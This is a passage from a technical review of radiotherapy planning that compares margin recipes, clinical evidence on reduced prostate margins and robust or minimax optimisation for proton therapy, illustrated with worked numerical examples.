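| Van Herk (2000) | 2.5Σ + 0.7σ | At least 95% of the dose throughout the CTV in 90% of patients | 8.0 mm |
| Stroom (1999) | 2Σ + 0.7σ | 95% of the dose to 99% of the CTV, on average | 6.7 mm |
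| Parker (2002) | Σ + √(σ² + Σ²) | At least 95% of the dose everywhere and the full dose to 95% of the volume, with no stated probability | 6.0 mm |

Stroom's criterion is an average over patients, so a few may have a sizeable underdosed region if the rest have none. Stroom tested the formula in realistic plans, which is an advantage over the van Herk recipe, an exact solution for an idealised plan. Parker's recipe can't be checked against a population of patients because it does not specify how many of them should meet its criterion.

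In the example, the van Herk and Parker margins differ by 2 mm, which is more than the clinic would gain from perfect contours. The difference is smaller when random errors dominate. *Quantifying 6D tumor motion and calculating PTV margins during liver stereotactic radiotherapy* applied about ten published recipes to one set of measured errors. On the axis with the most movement, Stroom's recipe gave a margin of 5.6 mm, Parker's 5.9 mm and van Herk's 6.2 mm.

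A margin recipe can also aim at tumour control directly. The conference abstract *Radiobiologically motivated margin prescriptions* simulates groups of patients with a tumour of circular cross-section and uses a standard model to predict tumour control from the dose. A margin of 1.2Σ + 0.7σ was enough to bring the probability of control within one percentage point of that with a very large margin. For the four patients, that would be 4.6 mm. The simulations suggest that the minimum dose is a strict criterion, since a small underdosed spot at the rim seldom determines whether the tumour survives. But the result depends on the control model, whose predictions are themselves uncertain, and on treating the tumour as two-dimensional.

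### Where the assumptions fail

The blurring step assumes that the random shifts have many sessions in which to average out. As *A novel CBCT-based method for derivation of CTV-PTV margins* points out, the standard recipe in effect assumes an infinite number. For a course of N sessions, the clinic replaces Σ with the effective systematic error Σ_eff from the previous section, which already contains σ²/N, and reduces the random error to match:

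σ_eff² = σ² (N − 1)/N

The clinic then uses 2.5Σ_eff + 0.7σ_eff, as *Quantifying setup uncertainty between computed tomography guidance and magnetic resonance guidance* does for 15 sessions. For the four patients, correcting for five sessions would raise the margin only from 8.0 to 8.2 mm. The correction matters much more when Σ is small and σ is large, as is typical of online adaptive radiotherapy, where daily replanning removes most of the systematic error. With Σ = 0.5 mm, σ = 2.7 mm and five sessions, the uncorrected recipe gives 3.1 mm and the corrected one 5.0 mm.

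The derivation also assumes that the target moves without turning or changing shape, so its result is a lower limit. If a prostate tilts by 5 degrees, a point 30 mm from the axis of rotation moves by 2.6 mm while a point on the axis does not move, so no single shift describes the motion. The Cork budget counts rotation and change of shape as extra systematic errors. This is a reasonable approximation for small rotations of a nearly round organ, but it works less well for organs such as the bladder, which can double in size between sessions.

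The margin calculation also assumes that errors are normally distributed. Breathing violates this assumption mildly, because a lung tumour spends more time near the end of the breath out than at the top of the breath in. The violation is more serious when errors are small in most patients and large in a few, as may well happen with a contouring network. As an invented example, suppose a network's contouring error has a standard deviation of 1.5 mm in 95% of patients and 6 mm in the other 5%, who have unusual anatomy. Together with the 2.2 mm of position error, the pooled Σ is 2.9 mm, and the margin allows 7.3 mm for systematic shifts. That covers 95% of the ordinary patients and 28% of the unusual ones. Overall coverage is about 92%, so the clinic meets its 90% target even though most of the unusual patients are underdosed somewhere. Identifying the unusual patients and giving them a different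 contour or margin would be better than widening the margin for everyone.

According to IPEM, gross errors, such as treating the wrong site or badly misplacing a beam, are too large for any margin to cover, and staff must correct them before treatment starts. A 10 mm threshold for gross errors suits a wide range of sites, and the preferred check is an image taken immediately before the first dose. A network that outlines the wrong structure also makes a gross error. Including that case in the estimate of Σ would enlarge the margin for all the other patients without protecting the affected one.

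Both steps of the derivation also assume that the dose keeps its shape when the patient moves, which is false for protons. Proton planners mostly optimise against a set of possible errors instead, as the next section describes.

### When the tumour does not fill the target

The recipe treats every part of the CTV as equally important, which is unrealistic in the prostate. The visible tumour contains about 95 to 98% of the cancer, and the rest is in small deposits scattered through the gland. Oncologists include the whole prostate in the CTV because they cannot see where those deposits are. If the dose misses a sliver at the edge, that sliver will often contain no cancer.

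In *Are the CTV-to-PTV margins currently used in online adaptive radiotherapy*, Dassen, van Herk (who devised the recipe) and colleagues (2026) estimated how much margin this could save. They sampled between one and ten cancer deposits, each 0.02 to 0.2 cm³, from a map of where cancer occurs in the prostate, compiled from 158 surgically removed glands. They then simulated five-session treatments with 5,000 combinations of errors and looked for the smallest margin that gave the deposits at least 95% of the dose in 90% of the simulations.

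With Σ = 0.5 mm and σ = 1.5 mm, the whole prostate needed a margin of 3 mm, and the deposits needed 1 mm or none. With σ = 2.7 mm, the whole prostate needed 5 mm, and 3 mm was enough for the deposits except in the worst case of ten large ones. The investigators concluded that clinics could cut the margin around the prostate by about 2 mm.

This applies only if the visible tumour has an adequate margin of its own, which may be hard to provide. MRI tends to show tumours as smaller than they are. Dassen and colleagues cite studies in which the tumour outline on MRI had to be expanded by 1 to 9 mm to match the tumour seen under the microscope. The simulations also leave out rotation and change of shape. Two trials of MRI-guided treatment, DESTINATION-MRL and DESTINATION 2, are testing a margin of 0 mm around the CTV.

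The simulation also bears on learned models. A margin recipe calculates the required width from the geometric error, without considering the error's consequences. A network that predicted where cancer is likely to be could supply that information. But any reduction in the margin would then depend on the network being right where it predicts no cancer, and a clinic seldom finds out when the network is wrong.

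### Margins for healthy organs

A plan also has to protect the organs at risk when the patient moves. Planners can draw a margin around an organ, as they do around the target, but they often don't. In *Accuracy-dependent dose-constraints and dose-based safety margins for organs-at-risk*, Stroom, Vieira and colleagues (2025) proposed a margin measured in gray instead of millimetres.

Their starting point is that published dose limits already include an allowance for error. Suppose a study found complications in 5% of patients whose planned dose to an organ was at the limit. The doses those patients really received varied around the plan. If the complications occurred in the 5% who received the most, the dose that causes harm is higher than the planned limit. For a normal distribution,

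D_true = D_published + z · SD + MD

where SD is the standard deviation of the difference between delivered and planned dose, MD is its mean, and z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the worst cases (1.64 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%). The dose-based margin is z · SD + MD. A clinic with different errors subtracts its own margin from D_true and gets a new planning limit with the same expected complication rate.

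For example, suppose a published limit of 50 Gy has a 5% complication rate, and the original study had an SD of 3 Gy and an MD of zero. The true threshold is then 50 + 1.64 × 3, or 54.9 Gy. A modern clinic with an SD of 2 Gy can plan up to 54.9 − 1.64 × 2, or 51.6 Gy. A clinic less accurate than the original one would have to set its limit below 50 Gy.

Stroom and colleagues simulated errors in 552 plans for 348 patients, covering 1,005 organs. They assumed that accuracy had improved from 2.5 mm and 3% of dose, when the limits were published, to 1.5 mm and 2% now. The published limits contained an average margin of 4.5 Gy, or 18%, and could rise by an average of 1.2 Gy. Position errors mattered about three times as much as dose errors. The model also implies that a steep dose gradient beside an organ protects it less than the plan suggests, because a small shift changes the dose a great deal.

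The evidence for the model is thin. Nobody knows how large the errors were in the original studies, so the team simulated errors in its own modern plans, which have steeper dose gradients and probably exaggerate the margin. The model also attributes every complication to a high dose, though some patients are simply more sensitive to radiation. It did match the one published value available for comparison, the dose that harms the spinal cord in half of patients, which converts to 62 Gy in 25 sessions. Stroom and colleagues recommend that other hospitals verify the method before anyone uses it on patients. The method would probably be used to raise dose limits, so a mistake could expose patients to dangerous doses.

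This approach has one advantage over the recipes for tumours because it begins with a complication rate that clinicians observed. Stroom and colleagues note that no one has shown clinically, even in small animals, that a recipe allowing a 5% underdose in 10% of patients delivers 90% tumour control. The 95% and 90% figures are conventions about dose. Clinical studies would have to determine whether margins of this size are too wide or too narrow for patients.

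### What happened to patients with smaller margins

The best-designed study is the MIRAGE trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, which Kishan, Ma and colleagues (2023) reported in *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Guided vs Computed Tomography–Guided Stereotactic Body Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*. It randomly assigned men with prostate cancer to receive 40 Gy in five sessions with either CT guidance and a 4 mm margin or MRI guidance and a 2 mm margin. In all, 156 men received their assigned treatment.

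The main outcome was moderate or worse (grade 2 or higher) urinary side effects within 90 days. They occurred in 19 of 78 men (24.4%) in the MRI group and 33 of 76 (43.4%) in the CT group. Bowel side effects of the same severity occurred in none of the MRI group and 10.5% of the CT group. Two-year results also showed fewer late urinary and bowel side effects with MRI guidance.

The trial's two groups differed in more than the margin. The MRI machine imaged the prostate four times a second and stopped the beam automatically if more than a tenth of the prostate moved outside a 3 mm boundary. Staff in the CT group aligned implanted markers before the session and did not monitor movement during it. Rectal dose did not differ between the groups, apparently because the CT machine's technique fitted the dose more closely to the target and made up for the wider margin. So a lower planned rectal dose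 can't by itself explain the difference in bowel side effects. Kishan and colleagues suggest that better alignment and the automatic beam-hold may explain it.

The trial was also limited to one hospital. Patients and doctors knew which treatment each man had received, and doctors graded the side effects. The men's own overall urinary scores did not differ significantly between the groups, although large short-term increases in urinary symptoms were less common with MRI. The rate of urinary side effects in the CT group was higher than the 29% reported in an earlier trial with a lower dose. Most important for the choice of margin, the trial's main outcome was toxicity, and a follow-up of 90 days is far too short to show whether the smaller margin lets more cancers return.

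In *Dosimetric Comparison of Magnetic Resonance Imaging-guided Versus Reduced-margin Computed Tomography-guided…*, Courtney, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the margin by replanning the treatments of 16 men from the CT group with margins of 3 and 2 mm. The median share of the rectum receiving 36 Gy or more fell from 3.0% to 1.9% with 3 mm and 0.7% with 2 mm. A complication model, which predicts the probability of a side effect from the dose, predicted a 56% lower risk of rectal toxicity with 3 mm and a 78% lower risk with 2 mm. For the bladder, it predicted a 96% reduction with either margin, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the investigators regard it as an overestimate. They caution that the absolute probabilities from such models may be unreliable.

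Replanning on a computer measures the benefit of a smaller margin but not the risk, which arises when the patient moves. The patient lies still in the plan, so a 2 mm margin covers the target as well as a 4 mm one and always spares more healthy tissue. If a margin covers exactly 90% of patients and consists entirely of allowance for systematic error, halving it to 1.25Σ reduces coverage to 33% of patients. Courtney and colleagues therefore propose combining the 2 mm margin for CT guidance with repeated imaging and an automatic beam-hold, and plan to test the combination in a trial.

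Some evidence suggests that margins can become too small to control the cancer. Engels and colleagues (2014) looked back at biochemical failure in 50 men treated for prostate cancer. Biochemical failure is a rise in the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) that usually means the cancer has returned. After five years, 96% of the men with a 6 mm margin were free of it, compared with 74% of those with tighter margins. In an earlier Engels study, men who had image guidance and margins of 3 to 5 mm also did worse than men who had no image guidance and margins of 6 to 10 mm.

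The 2014 study was small and not randomised. If its groups were equal in size, the difference would be five or six men, and other differences between the groups could explain part of it. Still, the result is hard to dismiss, because one might expect accurate alignment to make the tighter margins safe.

Larger groups of patients have had their margins reduced without visible harm. *Improvement in toxicity in high risk prostate cancer patients* (Sveistrup, Munck af Rosenschöld and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 503 men treated in Copenhagen. The first 115 had margins of 1 to 2 cm and no daily imaging. The next 388 had implanted markers, daily imaging and margins of 5 mm, or 7 mm in the head–foot direction. Within two years, 57.3% of the earlier group and 5.8% of the later one had moderate or worse bowel side effects. After three years, 86.0% of the earlier group and 90.3% of the later one were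 free of biochemical failure, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This comparison also mixes several changes, because the later group had a more precise technique, stricter dose limits for the rectum and a slightly higher dose. Most men in both groups had two years of hormone therapy, which suppresses PSA and can delay signs of relapse, so three years is early to judge. In the earlier group, investigators counted 13 of the 41 relapses from the start of further hormone treatment, before PSA reached the usual threshold, which may have made that group look worse.

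*Advances in Image-Guided Radiotherapy in the Treatment of Oral Cavity Cancer* (Nien, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of head and neck cancer treated with and without image guidance. Without it, recurrences at the edge of the treated region made up as much as 83% of all local and regional recurrences when the margin was 3 mm, and between 15.6% and 53% when it was 5 mm. With it, one group of investigators found edge recurrences in 7% of patients with 5 mm margins and 5% of patients with 3 mm margins. These last two figures are shares of patients rather than of recurrences, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

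The review also compares 79 patients who had 5 mm margins and no image guidance with 73 who had 3 mm margins and image guidance. Recurrence in the treated region was 24% in the first group and 6.8% in the second, and five-year survival was 48% and 87%. A gap of that size is much larger than a few millimetres of accuracy could plausibly produce, so the groups probably differed in other ways.

The reassuring cohorts seem to differ from the Engels patients mainly in whether the margin still covered the errors that remained after imaging. Aligning markers before each session removes most of the error in the patient's position, but not errors in the contour, rotation, or movement during the session. In the Cork budget for prostate patients with daily imaging, 2.5 times the total Σ is 3.7 mm to the left, 5.3 mm to the back and 6.5 mm towards the head, before any allowance for random errors. The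 Copenhagen margins of 5 and 7 mm are close to those figures, while the 3 to 5 mm margins of the earlier Engels study fall short of them in some directions. This pattern is consistent with the recipe, but it is only suggestive because errors differ between hospitals.

MIRAGE combined the 2 mm margin with monitoring that also limited movement during the session and with contours drawn using MRI, so the remaining errors were probably smaller than in either of these groups. The margin's effect on tumour control is still unclear. Patients at a clinic that copied the 2 mm margin without the monitoring would be in a position closer to that of the Engels patients.

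The cohorts were also too small to detect a modest increase in relapse. If smaller margins lowered the proportion of men free of relapse from 90% to 87%, a trial would need roughly 1,800 men in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Copenhagen groups had 115 and 388 men.

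## Planning against a set of possible errors

A margin protects the tumour by enlarging the region that receives the full dose. Robust optimisation instead keeps the target as the oncologist drew it and accounts for errors in the optimisation itself. The planner lists the errors the plan has to withstand, the software computes the dose under each one, and the optimiser looks for the plan with the best worst-case result. Unkelbach, Alber and colleagues describe the method in *Robust radiotherapy planning* as a response to the limits of the planning target volume (PTV), which are most serious in proton therapy.

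The list of errors is the uncertainty set, S, and each error s in it is a scenario with its own dose matrix Dₛ. Let L be the loss, a single number that grows when the tumour receives too little dose or the organs too much. The robust plan is the list of beam intensities w that solves

minimise over w ≥ 0: the maximum over s in S of L(Dₛw)

If S contains only the scenario "no error", the solution is the nominal plan. Each scenario added to S can only raise the worst loss or leave it unchanged, so a plan that protects against errors is usually somewhat worse than the nominal plan when no error occurs.

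### Two beams and the price of robustness

An invented example with two beams shows why planning for a possible error can increase the dose to a nearby organ. Beam A gives the tumour 1.0 Gy per unit of intensity, or 0.7 Gy if the error occurs. Beam B gives the tumour 0.8 Gy per unit in either case. Each unit of A gives the organ 0.2 Gy, and each unit of B gives it 0.3 Gy. The tumour must receive between 60 and 66 Gy.

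Beam A gives the organ less dose for each gray it delivers to the tumour, so the nominal plan uses 60 units of A and none of B. The organ receives 12 Gy. If the error occurs, the tumour receives only 42 Gy.

Turning up beam A does not solve the problem, because it would need 85.7 units to give the tumour 60 Gy under the error and would then deliver 85.7 Gy if the error did not occur. The robust plan uses 20 units of A and 57.5 units of B. The tumour receives 20 + 46 = 66 Gy without the error and 14 + 46 = 60 Gy with it, so the plan meets both limits. The organ receives 4 + 17.25 = 21.25 Gy.

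The price of robustness is how much worse the robust plan is than the nominal plan when the prediction is right. Here it is 21.25 − 12 = 9.25 Gy of extra dose to the organ. The clinic accepts this for every patient, including those for whom the error never happens.

The price depends on the size of the error that the plan has to withstand:

| Largest loss in beam A | Units of A | Units of B | Organ dose | Price |
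|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 12.0 Gy | 0 |
| 10% | 60 | 7.5 | 14.25 Gy | 2.25 Gy |
| 20% | 30 | 45 | 19.5 Gy | 7.5 Gy |
| 30% | 20 | 57.5 | 21.25 Gy | 9.25 Gy |
| 50% | 0 | 75 | 22.5 Gy | 10.5 Gy |

Reducing the possible error from 20% to 10% would lower the organ's dose by 5.25 Gy, but reducing it from 30% to 20% would lower the dose by only 1.75 Gy. Once the plan relies mostly on beam B, a larger error in beam A makes little difference.

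Sometimes no plan can meet every requirement in every scenario. Without beam B, the tumour would need at least 85.7 units of A in one scenario and at most 66 in the other. Planning software therefore usually turns some of the requirements into penalties, as in the nominal problem, and minimises the total penalty in the worst scenario.

### Worst case for a voxel, an objective or a whole plan

The maximum in the formula can apply to the whole plan, to each objective separately or to each voxel separately, and the choice affects how cautious the plan is.

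Suppose an organ lies to the right of a tumour that needs 60 Gy. If the patient lies too far to the left, the dose lands too far to the right. The left edge of the tumour receives 54 Gy, and the organ receives 8 Gy more than its limit. If the patient lies too far to the right, the right edge of the tumour receives 50 Gy and the organ stays within its limit. With squared deviations as penalties, the two scenarios look like this:

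| Scenario | Left edge of tumour | Right edge of tumour | Organ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient too far left | 36 | 0 | 64 | 100 |
| Patient too far right | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The worst case for the whole plan is 100. Calculating it separately for each objective adds the tumour's worst scenario (100) to the organ's (64), giving 164. Calculating it separately for each voxel adds the worst value at each location (36 + 100 + 64), giving 200.

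The patient can't lie too far left and too far right at once, so the per-voxel version guards against a dose that no single error could produce. The optimiser then gives organs extra dose to reduce a penalty of 200 when the real penalty is never above 100. *Robust optimization of radiation therapy accounting for geometric uncertainty* (Fredriksson, 2013) compares the three formulations and makes the same point. It also cites a comparison by Casiraghi and colleagues, who found that the worst whole-plan scenarios predicted the range of dose-volume curves accurately, while the per-voxel version was too pessimistic.

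The cautious versions remain in use because they are convenient. In the per-voxel version, the software finds the lowest and highest dose in each voxel across all scenarios and applies ordinary penalties to those two dose distributions. If the errors of different beams are independent, the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of beams, and the per-voxel version can avoid listing them all. The per-objective version gives each clinical goal its own worst-case number, which helps planners compare trade-offs between goals. In a proton comparison that Fredriksson cites, even the per-voxel version covered the target more reliably than margins did and gave lower doses to healthy tissue.

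### Minimax planning for protons

*Minimax optimization for handling range and setup uncertainties in proton therapy* (Fredriksson, Forsgren and Hårdemark, 2011) introduced the whole-plan version to proton planning. "Minimax" means minimising the maximum. Its set of possible errors covers setup errors, in which the patient lies in the wrong position, and range errors, in which the protons stop too early or too late because the software's estimate of tissue density was wrong.

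A typical set is fairly small. *A K-adaptability Approach to Proton Radiation Therapy Robust Treatment Planning* (Qiu, Ajdari and colleagues, 2025) uses 19 positions: the planned position, six shifts of 3 mm along the main axes and twelve diagonal shifts. Each is combined with a range error of −3%, 0 or +3%, giving 57 scenarios. The worst scenarios usually lie at the edge of the set, according to Fredriksson, so planners can often leave out the smaller errors to save computing time.

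The maximum of several functions has kinks where the worst scenario changes from one to another, and optimisers that follow gradients can have trouble there. The usual solution is to add a variable λ and solve an equivalent problem:

minimise λ, subject to L(Dₛw) ≤ λ for every s in S

Minimax plans can protect the tumour better than a margin because the optimiser calculates how each error would change the dose. Modern proton plans often combine beams that each deliver a very uneven dose, with steep changes that fit together when the patient is in the right place. A small shift misaligns these doses and leaves cold spots inside the tumour, which a margin around the outside does not prevent. The minimax optimiser chooses beam patterns that avoid these cold spots.

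The 2011 paper tested this on three patients: one with a lung tumour, one with a tumour around the spinal cord and titanium bolts nearby, and one with prostate cancer. In all three, the minimax plans covered the target more reliably and gave the organs less dose than plans made with margins, whether or not the margin plans used two common workarounds: making each beam's dose uniform, and replacing the low densities in the target region with higher ones during planning.

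van Dijk, Steenbakkers and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Intensity Modulated Proton Therapy (IMPT) Increases Estimated Clinical Benefit*, found a larger gap in ten patients with head and neck cancer. The minimax proton plans met the robustness criterion in every error scenario, but only one of the 40 margin-based proton plans did. The photon plans also passed in every scenario, which fits the earlier explanation that margins work when a shift leaves the shape of the dose almost unchanged. These tests used computed errors, and a plan optimised against such scenarios has an advantage when the test consists of similar ones.

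Each minimax scenario applies the same error at every session. This is right for systematic errors but pessimistic for random errors, which partly cancel over a long course of treatment.

### From the nominal plan to the full margin

Breathing illustrates how the size of the set affects the plan. In *Robust Management of Motion Uncertainty in Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy*, Bortfeld, Chan and colleagues (2008) divided the breath into five phases and computed the dose in each. As in the two-phase example from the first section, the total dose to a tumour voxel is the average of the phase doses, weighted by the share of time the patient spends in each phase. The shares are uncertain, and each may lie anywhere between a lower and an upper limit, as long as all five add up to 1. The plan must give every tumour voxel at least 72 Gy for every allowed combination of shares.

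There are infinitely many such combinations, but the worst one is easy to find. The software ranks the phases by the dose they give the voxel, then moves as much time as the limits allow from the high-dose phases to the low-dose ones. A standard result in linear programming, called duality, lets the software express this worst case with a finite number of extra variables and constraints. For the lung patient in the study, this increased the number of variables from 1,625 to 67,565 and the solution time from 3 to 13 minutes.

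In the two-phase example, the doses needed depend on the limits set on the time spent in each phase. Phase doses of 40 and 80 Gy were enough for a total of 60 Gy only if the low-dose phase took no more than half the time. If it may take from 30% to 70% of the time, phase doses of 54 and 74 Gy are safe, because 0.7 × 54 + 0.3 × 74 = 60. If it may take all of the time, both phases have to give 60 Gy.

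This last case is a full margin, since the tumour receives the full dose wherever it goes. Bortfeld and colleagues proved that their model gives exactly the margin plan when any share is possible, and exactly the nominal plan when the limits allow no deviation. Sets between these extremes give plans between the two. (The margin here is wider than one from the van Herk recipe, which assumes a distribution of errors and accepts a miss in 10% of patients.)

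To set the limits, the investigators used recordings of how five patients breathed during their treatment. An infrared camera tracked a marker on the chest or abdomen. For each earlier patient, they measured how far the daily time shares departed from those on the planning day, and applied the largest relative departures to the new patient's planning-day shares. They built the set from four patients and tested the plans on the breathing of the fifth. This table gives the average results over 78 recordings from one such test:

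| Plan | Lowest dose in the tumour | Dose to the left lung |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 67.7 Gy | 17.4 Gy |
| Robust | 71.4 Gy | 18.2 Gy |
| Margin | 72.0 Gy | 20.4 Gy |

The robust plan gave the lung about 11% less dose than the margin plan and 0.8 Gy more than the nominal plan. In the worst recording, the lowest tumour dose was 71.2 Gy with the robust plan and 66.3 Gy with the nominal plan. In another test, with a different patient held out, the average was 71.9 Gy with the robust plan and fell to 64.3 Gy with the nominal plan.

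The robust plan guaranteed 72 Gy for every breathing pattern in the set, so a result of 71.2 Gy means that the fifth patient sometimes breathed in a way the other four had not. The shortfall was small, but five people are too few to show how large it could be. All the tests also used the anatomy of one patient, with a tumour in the lower left lung, and the model assumes that the tumour always follows the same path and only the timing varies.

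### How large the set should be

The set of errors must be large enough to protect the tumour, but making it larger than that exposes the organs to extra radiation for no benefit. A robustness recipe converts the measured errors, Σ and σ, into the size of the shifts that the planner should include in minimax planning, just as a margin recipe converts them into a margin for the PTV.

van der Voort, van de Water and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness recipe for minimax robust optimisation in IMPT for oropharyngeal cancer patients*, derived one for cancers of the throat. They made plans with many different settings and simulated whole courses of treatment with random and systematic errors. They then looked for the largest errors that each setting could tolerate. A plan passed if at least 98% of the CTV received at least 95% of the prescribed dose in 98% of the simulated treatments. For tumours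 that need treatment on one side of the neck, the required shift in millimetres is

SR = −0.15Σ² + 0.27σ² + 1.85Σ − 0.06σ + 1.22

and for those that need it on both sides it is

SR = −0.07Σ² + 0.19σ² + 1.34Σ − 0.07σ + 1.17

With Σ and σ both 1.5 mm, the formulas give shifts of 4.2 mm for one side and 3.3 mm for both. The van Herk margin for the same errors would be 4.8 mm, but the shifts and the margin have different pass criteria, so a smaller shift does not mean an equal reduction in margin. As in the margin recipe, systematic errors have a larger effect than random ones.

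The range setting depends only on the standard deviation of the range error. If the standard deviation is 1%, the planner should include range errors of 3%. If it is 2%, the planner should include range errors of 3% for one-sided treatment and 4% for two-sided treatment.

Each formula came from the plans of a single patient. The team tested both on 12 patients with two plans each, and 22 of the 24 plans passed. The other two narrowly failed, with adequate coverage in 97.8% and 97.9% of the simulated treatments. In the full paper, *Robustness Recipes for Minimax Robust Optimization in Intensity Modulated Proton Therapy* (2016), 34 of 36 plans passed. This is good evidence that the formulas work in throat cancer for the kinds of error the team simulated. It is weak evidence for other parts of the body, where the tissue around the tumour is different. Coverage was the only criterion, so the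 formulas do not account for harm to organs.

A clinic can work out how much planning against larger errors adds to organ doses and complication risks by planning the same patients several times with error sets of different sizes. *The price of robustness* (2016) did this for 20 throat cancer cases, with setup errors from 1 to 7 mm.

Planning for a larger set of errors can give worse protection. If no plan can meet the clinical goals in every scenario, the minimax optimiser concentrates on the scenarios where the goals cannot be met, and the plan gets worse in the others. In his 2013 thesis, Fredriksson describes a method that shrinks the set until the goals are achievable. In one prostate and one lung case, the plans for the smaller set met more of the goals, even when he tested them against the original, larger errors.

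The dose a plan must deliver also depends on how many errors it has to withstand at once. In *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004), a paper on general optimisation, the planner sets a budget, Γ, on how many uncertain numbers may take their worst values together. Suppose ten equal beams treat a tumour that needs 60 Gy, each beam may lose up to 20% of its dose, and the dose limit is 66 Gy. To withstand losses in all ten beams, the plan has to deliver 75 Gy when nothing goes wrong, which exceeds the limit. With a budget of three, 63.8 Gy is enough.

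A budget is reasonable if the errors are independent, because many are then unlikely to go wrong in the same direction. For n independent errors that are equally likely to help or harm, Bertsimas and Sim proved that the probability of breaking the requirement is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). With 1,000 uncertain numbers, a budget of 100 keeps that probability below 1%. The bound does not hold if the errors have a common cause. For example, a mistake in converting the CT scan's densities into proton ranges would affect all ten beams, and a budget of three would not cover it.

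Clinics still differ in how they make these choices. Sterpin, Widesott and colleagues (2024) reviewed the proton literature in *Robustness evaluation of pencil beam scanning proton therapy treatment planning* and found no consensus on the methods or settings for optimising or testing plans. The tests are not all mathematically equivalent, so "robust" may mean different things in different clinics' reports.

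### Recent alternatives

A single plan for all scenarios has to compromise between them. With K-adaptability, a clinic reduces this compromise by preparing K plans in advance and using the one that best suits the error on the day. In the two-beam example, it could prepare the nominal plan and a second plan with 85.7 units of beam A. The organ would receive 12 Gy without the error and 17.1 Gy with it, compared with 21.25 Gy in both cases under the robust plan. But if staff used the second plan when there was no error, the tumour would receive 85.7 Gy.

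Qiu and colleagues tested the approach on five head and neck patients with a prescription of 57 Gy. Their software grouped the 57 scenarios by how well the same plan worked for them, then made a robust plan for each group. Compared with a single robust plan, two plans raised the lowest tumour dose in the worst scenario by an average of 1.04 Gy, five plans by 2.57 Gy and 57 plans by 4.52 Gy. About 15 plans were enough for the full benefit. The calculation took an average of about 18 hours per patient, and staff would have to check every plan before use.

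These gains assume that the clinic knows the day's error exactly. Imaging can show the patient's position, but no clinic can yet measure exactly where the protons stop. The results are therefore an upper limit on what the method could achieve today. Only part of the improvement would remain if each plan had to cover all the range errors.

Computing time is the main obstacle when planners want to compare many robust plans for one patient. In *Trading robustness*, Cristoforetti, Süss and colleagues (2026) replace the scenarios with two matrices, each computed once. One gives the expected dose in each voxel. The other, Ω, gives the average variance of the dose over the N voxels of a structure, which is wᵀΩw/N. The optimiser treats low variance as another goal, alongside tumour dose and organ dose. This "scenario-free" optimisation took about 1.5 times as long as nominal planning, however many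 scenarios went into the matrices.

One test of scenario-free planning used the scans of one lung cancer patient and 100 random setup and range errors. A scenario passed if at least 95% of the clinical target volume received at least 95% of the prescribed dose. With a 4 mm margin, 80% of the scenarios passed, compared with 92% for the scenario-free plan. The share of the lung that received 20 Gy or more was also slightly lower with the scenario-free plan, at 44.6% compared with 45.9%. When the optimiser put organ doses first and variance second, 89% of the scenarios passed. When it put variance in the tumour first, all passed, but the organs received more dose.

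A low variance does not guarantee any particular pass rate, so planners have to test each plan afterwards. Variance also counts doses above the average as heavily as doses below it, although underdosing the tumour is usually worse than overdosing it. Cristoforetti and colleagues tested the plans on the same 100 scenarios used to make them, so the results probably look better than they would on new scenarios.

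*Inverse robustness* treats the size of the set of possible errors as a quantity to maximise. In *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming*, Schröeder, Censor and colleagues (2026) allow each entry of the dose matrix to be wrong by up to r × 2%, where r is between 0 and 1. The planner can then trade a larger r against a higher tumour dose or a lower skin dose. In one liver case, their method mapped the trade-offs with 19 computed plans, whereas solving the problem separately for 26 fixed values of r required 163. However, their method took 46 hours and 44 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 31 minutes for the separate solutions.

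The map was also inaccurate in places, because the software first solves an easier approximation of the problem. In one plan, r fell from 0.97 in the approximation to 0.41 in the real problem. The uncertainty set is also crude. Beam intensities can't be negative, so the worst case occurs when every entry is at its limit, and the method in effect tightens each dose limit by up to 2%. A patient shift instead changes the entries in a pattern, raising some and lowering others. For now, repeating the calculation with several fixed set sizes looks more practical for exploring this trade-off.

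### How robust plans fail

A robust plan's guarantee covers only the errors in the set. The plan may tolerate a slightly larger error of the same kind fairly well. In the two-beam example, if beam A lost 40% of its dose instead of the expected 30%, the tumour would still receive 58 Gy. An error of a kind the planner overlooked can do much more harm. If beam B lost 30% of its dose, the robust plan would deliver 20 + 0.7 × 46 = 52.2 Gy, while the nominal plan, which does not use beam B, would still deliver 60 Gy.

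The planning software does not flag this, because its report covers only the listed scenarios, and the plan passes all of them. Before treatment, planners can look for such weaknesses by testing the plan against larger errors than those in the set, or different kinds of error. During treatment, staff may discover the shortfall when they recompute the dose on a new image.

Contouring errors are a common example, because a standard set of shifts and range errors uses the same contours in every scenario. If a network has drawn the back of the prostate 3 mm too far forward, the plan is optimized to cover the wrong volume in all 57 scenarios. Planners can account for some of this error by including it in Σ when they choose the size of the shifts, but shifting the whole patient poorly represents a mistake on one side of the target. A later section describes scenario sets built from a learned model's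 errors on patients held out of training.

Shifts also poorly represent changes in anatomy, such as the weight loss and tumour shrinkage that occur over several weeks. A plan may withstand every 3 mm shift of the original scan and still fail on a scan taken in the fourth week. Fredriksson identifies anatomical change as an area where proton planning probably has more to gain.

Faasse-de Hoog, Hoogeman and colleagues (2016), in *Organ at risk dose parameters increased by daily anatomic changes in prostate cancer SBRT*, measured how daily changes in anatomy affected the dose in nine men whose photon treatment tracked markers in the prostate. They took a new CT scan before each of the four or five sessions and aligned it to the markers, so the prostate was in the right place. The mean dose to the part of the urethra just below the prostate was still 59% higher than planned on average, because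 the organs had moved relative to one another. A set of possible errors that contains only shifts of the whole patient does not include this kind of movement.

Planners can include scans of real changes in the patient in the set of possible errors. Cristoforetti and colleagues used ten scans from different phases of the breath. Reducing only the variance due to breathing also slightly reduced the variance due to setup and range errors, but they had to add a separate goal to reduce it further. Scans of changes that have not happened yet would have to come from other patients or from a model's predictions.

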